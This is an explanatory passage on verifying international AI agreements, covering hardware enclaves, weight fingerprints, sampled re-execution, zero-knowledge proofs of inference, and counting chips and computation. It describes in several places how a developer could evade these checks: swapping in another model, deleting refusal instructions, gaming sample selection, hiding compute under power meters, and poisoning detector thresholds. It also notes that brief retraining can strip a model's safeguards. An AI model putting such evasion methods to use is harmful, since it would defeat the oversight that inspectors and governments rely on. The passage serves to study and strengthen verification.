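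Warhead inspectors had trouble authenticating a device that the host supplied. AI inspectors would have similar trouble with an enclave, because the developer or its suppliers may control the chip, the cloud and the software.

In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this meant the evaluators had to trust Google more. The operating system's source code was public, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact files because the build required Google's private signing keys. AVERI could confirm that the machine was running software Google had published hashes for, but it couldn't independently show that the software matched the public code.

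These weaknesses are probably fixable. The evaluators could check the chip's signature themselves, and a third party could run the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against letting one party build the enclave's software alone, unless the others can rebuild it and compare the results.

The chip itself is a harder problem because its lowest layer of software is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that this layer is identical for every customer, so the operator of one machine cannot use it against a particular victim. An inspector could add protection by choosing a chip at random from a large stock, as a warhead inspector might choose a missile. This would expose tampering with a few chips, but not a flaw that the manufacturer had put in all of them.

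An American company and a British institute may be willing to trust Intel and Nvidia, but a Chinese inspector would have to trust these American manufacturers not to help their own government. Modern chips are far too intricate for the inspector to check with X-rays.

Even experts working with the owner's cooperation don't examine everything. Ten NCC Group consultants spent a total of 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a confidential service for users (NCC Group, 2025). The review covered the overall design, the encrypted channels and Google's own AI chips, but not the underlying confidential computing platform, based on AMD's enclave technology.

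### If someone could forge the signature

Attestation depends on the chip's digital signature. Someone who could forge that signature could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed enclave. The developer's key manager would then send that computer the key to the weights, or the inspector would send it the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned in 2025 that a breakthrough in code-breaking could seriously weaken these systems.

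On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the encryption and related methods that keep the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself rather than in one company's software. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the flaws did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

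Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether any enclave is affected. The announcement still gives developers and inspectors a reason to ask which signature schemes their hardware uses and whether those schemes can be replaced. A website can often change its cryptography with a software update, but an enclave's keys come from secrets built into the chip, so some machines might need new hardware.

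A thief could also copy the encrypted weights on their way to a cloud and keep them until someone found a way to decrypt them, even long after the test. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". A developer can reduce the risk by running the enclave in its own data centre, so that the encrypted weights never cross a public network.

Even a sound signature would not by itself show the inspector which model was loaded. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the enclave is a general loader that can run many models, and the weights arrive later as data. The attestation identifies only the loader. Unless the program also hashes the weights and reports the hash, a developer could load an older, weaker model and still pass every check.

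## Proving that the model in use is the model that was tested

An enclave that reports a hash of the weights can show an inspector which file it loaded. If evaluators test and accept a model in March, an inspector can compare hashes in June to check whether the data centres serving the developer's users still run that model. This is a template check, like comparing a warhead with one that inspectors have already accepted as genuine.

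*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three main difficulties when countries test each other's models: making sure that evaluators have the correct model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the tests effective.

### Fingerprinting the weights

The developer can bind itself to the tested file with a commitment, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file's contents. During the test, software that both sides have approved computes a hash of the weights, and the developer publishes it with the results. Later, the same software hashes the file on a working server, and the inspector compares the two hashes without seeing the weights.

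A toy model with four weights shows the principle. Store the weights as the whole numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5. Start from zero and, for each weight in turn, multiply the running total by 31, add the weight, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 997:

**12 → 379 → 812 → 252**

The fingerprint is 252. If the developer changes the second weight from 7 to 8, the sequence becomes:

**12 → 380 → 843 → 216**

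This toy hash has only 997 possible values, so someone trying to cheat could find a different model with the same fingerprint after about a thousand tries. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and there is no publicly known way to find two files with the same one. Its output is the same short length whether a model has four weights or a trillion.

A plain hash does let anyone who already has the same file recognise it. If a company had secretly built its product on a public model, rivals could expose it by hashing the public models and finding a match. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the file before hashing it and giving that number only to the approved software.

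A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, note that a registry of models must also cover things like the rules for choosing each token and the software version. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds the hidden instructions a company puts before every customer's prompt. If the registry omitted these instructions, a developer could keep the tested weights, delete an instruction to refuse questions about nerve agents, and still match the registry entry.

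### When an honest update breaks the match

The toy fingerprints 252 and 216 show that something changed, but not how much or whether it matters. The fingerprints stop matching whether a developer compresses the weights to save memory or retrains the model to help with cyberattacks.

Even honest compression is hard to recognise. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes a trial in which honestly compressing one model produced three different files, depending on how the compression software was built. None of them matched the file the publisher had released.

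A developer can deal with this by recording exactly which software it used. The inspector then repeats the compression on the tested weights inside a sealed system, which should produce an identical file. Checking only a sample of the result would take less work but could easily miss a small change. If someone has altered one block in a file of a million, checking 10,000 blocks at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* therefore favours repeating the whole compression.

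That shows where the new file came from, but the compressed model may still behave differently from the original. In early experiments by Lim and Yong, the small language model TinyLlama produced nonsense when a setting kept too little precision in one part of it.

The safest rule is to test again after every change. If each test took 20 business days, as in the EU's code of practice, a developer that updated its model every month would keep evaluators permanently busy. The alternative is to agree on how much a model may change before it must be tested again. A limit on how far the weights may move would be a poor measure, because rounding can move them further than retraining does while affecting the model's behaviour less. Suppose four weights are 0.52, −1.31, 0.88 and 2.07. Rounding them to one decimal place moves them by a total of 0.08, while retraining might move only the first, from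 0.52 to 0.56. A tolerance of 0.05 would reject the rounding and accept the retraining. Something similar can happen in a large model, because rounding errors tend to cancel out, whereas training moves the weights in directions that change behaviour.

A tolerance based on behaviour makes more sense. The inspector could run a short version of the original test after a minor update and the full version after a major one. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and a short test is more likely to miss a rare ability.

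### Repeating a sample of the work

A matching file in the data centre doesn't prove that customers' answers come from it. The developer could keep the March model for inspectors and use another for everyone else. An inspector can link the fingerprint to customers' answers by having some of the computation behind them repeated.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspector supplies and secures the chips, and the developer controls what information leaves. Their proposals combine into roughly this procedure:

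1. The developer records each prompt and answer, along with the random numbers that the model used to choose its words. It sends the inspector a hash of each record.
2. The inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The developer loads the matching records and the weights into the trusted cluster.
4. The cluster checks all the hashes, runs the model on the prompts and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.
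5. The cluster releases only a pass or a fail.

The developer must finalize its records before it learns which ones the inspector will pick. Lim and Yong tried a scheme in which the records determined the sample. On GPT-2, a cheating developer could fake part of the work, see whether the sample would include it, and if so try a slightly different fake. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong recommend using an outside source of randomness to choose the sample after the records are final, much as a warhead inspector assigns the detectors only after the host has prepared them.

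If a fraction *f* of the answers are false, and the cluster always recognises a false one, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers exposes the substitution is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

With 1 percent of answers false and a sample of 300:

**1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent**

A sample of 300 would be enough whether the service gave a million answers or a billion, because the total hardly matters. But a developer might reserve a dangerous model for a single customer. If that customer received one answer in a million, a sample of 300 would catch the dangerous model about 0.03 percent of the time, and the inspector would need about 3 million samples for a 95 percent chance. Sampling also detects only answers that differ from those the tested model would have given, so a retrained model that behaves normally until someone asks about pathogens would pass on every ordinary question.

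Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model. Customers' objections may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, since the records contain their prompts, and the developer might have to delete the records after a few days. The check covers only the answers that the developer records, so inspectors need another way to find unrecorded computing.

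### Why an honest repeat can give a different answer

Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

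AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are processing together. This usually changes the results only slightly, but when two possible tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model outputs. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token. An inspector who required identical text would therefore wrongly accuse some honest developers.

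Baker and colleagues list six reasons why repeated runs can differ, with a remedy for each, and conclude that exact repetition is feasible. For example, the developer can use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Some models also route a request differently depending on what else arrives at the same moment, so the cluster would have to repeat whole batches. These remedies all have drawbacks. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that making the results independent of the batch means rewriting much of the low-level software on the chips and then maintaining it.

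The random numbers can also get out of step. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running language models. Ollama doesn't draw a random number when its filters leave only one possible token, so a checking server that does draw one will use the wrong random numbers from then on.

Another approach is to accept some noise and look for differences too large for noise to explain. *DiFR* (2025) gives the checker the same random seed as the original run, so nearly all the tokens should match if the model is the same. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Subtler changes would presumably take more tokens to detect, or be indistinguishable from noise.

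The bigger drawback, as Song notes, is that these methods work only if the checker holds the weights. The trusted cluster must therefore hold them too, which gives thieves one more place to steal them from. The inspector doesn't get a copy as long as the cluster is as secure as both sides believe, but Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the problems still to solve.

### Proving the answer without showing the weights

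A zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the warhead test with bubble detectors, would let the weights stay with the developer. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes using such proofs to convince a user that a model's output is correct.

The developer's software first writes out the model's run as an enormous set of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications, and commits to the intermediate results. Random numbers then make it possible to check many operations at once. Suppose a weight is 3 and the developer claims these products:

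**3 × 14 = 42, 3 × 25 = 75, 3 × 9 = 28**

The last is wrong. Instead of repeating each multiplication, the checker picks random multipliers, say 2, 7 and 5, and uses them to combine the inputs and the claimed results:

**3 × (2 × 14 + 7 × 25 + 5 × 9) = 744**

**2 × 42 + 7 × 75 + 5 × 28 = 749**

The totals differ, so at least one product is false. A developer who doesn't know the multipliers in advance can't make the errors cancel except by luck. Lim and Yong describe the version for whole tables of numbers, known as a Freivalds check.

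In this example, the checker knows that the weight is 3. A zero-knowledge proof instead hides the weight behind the commitment and masks the other values with random numbers, much as the preloaded bubbles mask the neutron count in a warhead test. In the *NanoZK* (2026) protocol, the checker also compares the proof's commitment with the model's announced identity. If they match, a valid proof shows that the model with this fingerprint gave this answer to this prompt.

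### How long a proof takes

In early 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that a proof using the zkLLM system needed about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the same system at 341 times an ordinary run. Much of the gap arises because Baker and colleagues counted one new token per proof, while the later figure is for a proof covering 1,024 tokens at once.

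Systems have also become faster, though they don't all prove the same thing. *Sable* (2026) reports being 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and per token, but part of that gain comes from a better chip, and Sable doesn't hide the weights.

| Source | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time to make it | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, testing zkLLM | 7 billion | A run on 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | Yes |
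| *Sable* | 32 billion | A run on 1,000 tokens | Roughly 15 to 25 seconds, from its rate per token | No |
| Song | 0.6 billion | A random sample of the work behind one answer | 450 seconds | By design, but part of the mathematical argument is unfinished |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 pieces of a run on at most 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds | No |

The times come from different machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Results vary widely even for one system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model the same size as the one in the table. At the slow end, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed between 104 and 526 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove runs of only 16 tokens on versions of GPT-2.

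FlashProve, another 2026 system, has the most promising speed for an inspector, and it does hide the weights. According to *Sable*, FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight that the model uses. If that rate held for a model using a trillion weights per token, proving the results of the earlier 10-million-token test would take one chip about 65 days, or 100 chips about 16 hours. An inspector could accept that delay. Proving every answer to every customer would be less practical, since Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

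Lim and Yong save time by proving only a sample of the pieces. They always prove the pieces that handle the prompt and the answer, plus three more chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, a single check has a 3/161, or 1.9 percent, chance of finding it. By the same formula as before, it would take about 160 independent checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding the same fault.

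### The model in the proof and the model in service

Most of these systems prove results about a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which are easier to handle in proofs. Lim and Yong found that their whole-number model chose the same next token as the original about 85 percent of the time. A developer could serve customers the whole-number version so that the proof applies to the model they use. Otherwise, the proof applies only to a close approximation of that model.

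Song tries to avoid this by checking samples of the real run and allowing for ordinary rounding at each step. The resulting standard is loose. At the default settings, a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Tightening the limit to 10 percent makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The default may be enough for Song's main target, companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, but it leaves ample room in an answer for instructions on making a weapon.

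The secrecy is also incomplete. Baker and colleagues noted that none of the proof systems they reviewed hid the model's architecture. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that many systems still reveal it. Others can hide it, but they usually need more computation because the software can no longer use shortcuts suited to one design. Song's method conceals the weights, the hidden instructions and the model's private reasoning, but it still reveals the rough dimensions of some models.

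Methods that require less computation can reveal more of the model. The main proposal in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is a spot check that takes milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the actual weights. These weights and the data needed to authenticate them take up about 1.7 megabytes per proof. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each is 14 gigabytes, so someone would need at least 8,000 proofs to assemble it. An inspector would be unlikely to request that many, but a commercial service could easily produce them.

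### Proving how a model was updated

Proofs could also help with updates. The developer would prove how it turned the March model into the June one, without revealing either. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving a thousand steps on the larger model one after another would take almost three days. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which also concerns training, reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and a 512-token challenge. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

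With such a proof, an inspector could confirm that an update used one agreed set of examples. Someone would still have to judge the examples, because training on a few dozen can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

### Why the reference model has to be safe

A developer could use these methods to prove that the model with a given fingerprint scored 12 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The proof couldn't show that the test measured the danger. The questions might cover textbook facts when the real risk is that the model can help a novice fix a failed experiment. Baker and colleagues accept that a verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the rule behind it achieves its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the problems of security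 and identity.

An AI inspector could choose a server at random from those serving customers and test the model on it, just as warhead inspectors would take their reference warhead from an active missile. A developer that wanted to show evaluators a weaker model would then have to sell that model to customers too.

That is enough for a warhead, because the reference only has to be a real weapon. A reference model has to be safe, and running on a commercial server is no evidence that it is. If evaluators later find a dangerous ability they missed, the fingerprint would at least help inspectors locate the servers running that model, though not a stolen copy.

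## Counting computation instead of examining weights

Another proposal for inspecting AI is modelled on uranium enrichment plants, where inspectors count the uranium but the centrifuge design stays private. Inspectors would count AI chips and the computation they perform, and developers would keep their weights private. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working for months, which is hard to hide.

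### Why chips are the thing to count

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares what an inspector might count. Training data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings, so inspectors can keep track of them without intruding on much else.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms produce the fast memory they need. With so few manufacturers, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

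Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect inspectors could trace most of the rest but would still be missing around a million, or 5 percent of the total. These missing chips are the closest counterpart to a nuclear plant's material unaccounted for.

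Counting chips in a known building is much easier. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors with access could start immediately, using cameras to check that no chips leave. But an inventory doesn't show what the chips are doing, so checking compliance with a rule about training or running models also requires an account of the computations they perform.

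### An account with a gap in it

In compute accounting, the developer declares its chips and everything it ran on them. The inspector estimates how much computing the chips did and subtracts the declared work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which suggests such accounts for cloud companies with restricted customers, gives a formula:

**Computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips**

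An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since it spends some of its time waiting for data. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40 percent:

**10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.11 × 10²⁵ operations**

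The developer declares 1.80 × 10²⁵ operations for training a new model, 0.90 × 10²⁵ for serving customers and 0.25 × 10²⁵ for experiments. In units of 10²⁵, that leaves:

**3.11 − 1.80 − 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.16, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained**

The gap is 5 percent of the total. If the inspector's estimate is only accurate to within 5 percent, the gap may just be measurement error, like the 3 kg missing from the uranium factory's accounts.

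But the uranium accounts were much more precise, with a standard error of 0.3 percent, and the missing 3 kg was only an eighth of a significant quantity. The closest equivalent to a significant quantity in AI is the amount of training computation a treaty would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations in four proposals. The lowest comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The unexplained 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to break that limit but would hardly matter under the highest one.

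Assuming an error of 5 percent is also optimistic. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task, hardware and software. If the developer in the example secretly reached 50 percent utilisation instead of 40, its chips would do another 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the gap in the account.

An inspector also cannot recount computation later. Stored uranium can be weighed again next year, but an hour of chip time leaves behind only its output, so instruments have to record the work as it happens. In this respect, computation resembles the separative work of a centrifuge plant more than its uranium. A developer that slips in an undeclared training run is doing much the same as an operator who uses spare capacity to enrich undeclared uranium.

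### What a power meter can rule out

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the work. Inspectors can compare the hours the chips were busy with the hours the declared work should have taken. They can infer the number of operations from the electricity used. Or they can check whether the detailed pattern of power use matches the declared work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies how much computation a developer could hide from an inspector who measures only total energy. Total energy is hard to convert into a count of operations because the energy per operation depends partly on the numbers being multiplied. On Nvidia's A100 chip, operations in the same number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

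Suppose a developer declares 100 operations. The inspector has to allow for the expensive kind, which would use 219 picojoules. If the developer runs the cheap kind, it uses only 110 and can spend the other 109 on hidden work. The cheapest hidden work in the experiments cost 0.51 picojoules per operation:

**109 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 214 hidden operations**

The chip would also need enough spare time to do the extra operations. The example exaggerates the threat, because the 0.51 figure comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. Running part of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the spare energy would be enough for only about 43 operations.

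Kimpson and colleagues calculated, taking both energy and time into account, that a power meter might miss hidden work equal to as much as 116 percent of a chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. In a test, they hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without using more energy than honest work could have.

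The upper limit falls to 5.9 percent only if the inspector can observe the chip's clock speed and re-run the declared work, and if the hidden work is limited to certain kinds. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. In the example of 10,000 chips, 5.9 percent of peak capacity would be 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or three times the unexplained gap. The measurements were also made on individual chips, and a cheat would have more places to hide work in a whole data centre.

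The pattern of power use is more promising for detecting secret training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering prompts. Software that had learned only those permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when the training was disguised. In a continuous test, the software caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

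The experiment used a tiny model, with 168 million weights. An operator could also sabotage the method by secretly training a model while the inspector recorded the permitted patterns. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the software completely missed one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Developers may also not accept a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a single meter for the whole site can detect the regular rhythm of many chips training in step, and that hiding this rhythm is expensive. None of these sensors reads the weights, but their readings also don't show whether a model is being trained to forecast the weather or design a virus.

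### Four claims and six layers of evidence

The framework by Baker and colleagues covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. An inspector has to confirm that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. That comes down to four claims:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- The rules allow that work.
- The known chips did no other large-scale work.
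- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheat will go for whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four claims:

| Layer | How it works | Contact with the weights | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | AI chips sign records of what they ran | Yes, inside the chip | Versions exist, but probably aren't secure enough |
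| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Possible, if weights pass through the tap | Unproven; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | None for the meters, but the repeats need the weights | Unproven, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | None needed | Ready to set up, but may not work |
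| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | None needed | Familiar from other fields, but people may lie |
| Intelligence | Governments spy on one another | None needed, though hackers might reach them | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

All three technical layers involve the weights. Inspectors need to know that the declared work happened before they can subtract it, and repeating a sample of that work requires the model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that developers declare their weights, data and code through an enclave or a trusted cluster.

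So counting computation fully restores the separation found in nuclear inspections, between what inspectors measure and what the host keeps secret, only under a simpler rule that limits how many chips someone may own. Inspectors could check such a rule by looking for hidden chips, without checking how the declared ones were used. Baker and colleagues also consider a list of chips much less sensitive than a record of their use.

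Even when a rule covers how a model is used, engineers can limit the inspector's contact with the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap for the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the inspector only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of each message to the inspector, so the developer can check that it contains nothing else. The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and have a secure facility examine the matching data.

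This tap would make it hard to send the finished weights from a secret training run out unnoticed, but it wouldn't prevent the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive. The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler approach that wouldn't require inspectors to see any code. They would restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send prompts and answers but too little for the groups to train a large model together efficiently.

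On-chip features would reveal the most about what a chip ran, but flaws in them would be expensive to fix. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024. A software update usually can't repair a hardware flaw. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

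The human layers work because large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Inspectors could invite employees to a secure office at regular intervals and keep every visit equally long, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. A government could respond by staffing the project with a small group of loyal people, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work.

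Baker and colleagues believe the six layers could eventually give states confidence in an agreement. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers for now, so an agreement reached soon would have to rely heavily on people.

### The IAEA tools that are easiest to copy

Krawec judged each of the IAEA's 24 tools by how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Krawec rated hardware inventories low. Voluntary reports got a medium rating because companies already publish some information about their models and could add more about computing use and outside audits.

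A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts got a high rating. The IAEA already has one for nuclear matters and updates it twice a day. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.

The easiest tools to copy are therefore those that require no measurement. IAEA analysts compare public information with a plant's accounts and inspection results. Researchers could soon gather the public information about AI, but they would have no accounts to compare it with. Inspectors could count the chips today if governments let them in, so the obstacle to a hardware list is mostly political.

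### When a small amount of computing is enough

The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. Two developers might each use 10²⁵ operations, one to train a model that translates novels and the other to train a model that finds flaws in banking software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says only that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk".

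The proxy also gets worse over time. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a developer will need only a twentieth as much after about three years. The 5 percent gap in the example would then match what all 10,000 chips can do in 90 days now.

Governments could respond by lowering the legal limit, but they would then have to find smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

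An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the example. At 40 percent utilisation, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. The container would take about ten months. Satellites are therefore already inadequate for enforcing the lowest proposed limit, even if nobody disguises the building.

Baker and colleagues accept that no such system can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely. They want inspectors to concentrate on the most advanced models, so that governments learn what new models can do and prepare defences before others catch up.

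Counting is even less effective against someone who already has a trained model. Running a trillion-weight model takes about ten chips, which is 0.1 percent of the data centre in the example and far below the 5 percent error. Baker and colleagues leave such small-scale use outside their framework. They doubt that power sensors or whistleblowers would catch it, though on-chip features and network taps might.

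Distillation also lets a developer catch up with less computing, and removing a model's safeguards can take only a few minutes of retraining. The draft treaty tries to address this with a lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. That limit is a sixteenth of the unexplained gap in the example, so enforcing it would require much more precise accounts.

### Finding the models that need testing

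These objections are not decisive, because counting is meant to complement tests of the models themselves. Baker and colleagues see a need for both, since inspectors could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about a hidden model.

The accounts can help inspectors find such models. In the example, the developer declared 1.80 × 10²⁵ operations for training, so a weights file should exist even if no customer has ever used the model. Inspectors can ask to test that model in an enclave and record its fingerprint. If the unexplained computing is larger than the margin of error, they have grounds to ask whether there is another model.

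Counting computation works well for the large training runs behind the most advanced models. It is much less useful for finding a stolen copy or a version altered with little computation, because making one barely shows up in records of computing use.

Testing can also show how precise the accounts need to be. If evaluators found dangerous abilities only in models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could tolerate a gap of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. But if a model trained with 10²⁴ had the same abilities, a gap of that size would be enough to train another such model without it showing in the accounts.
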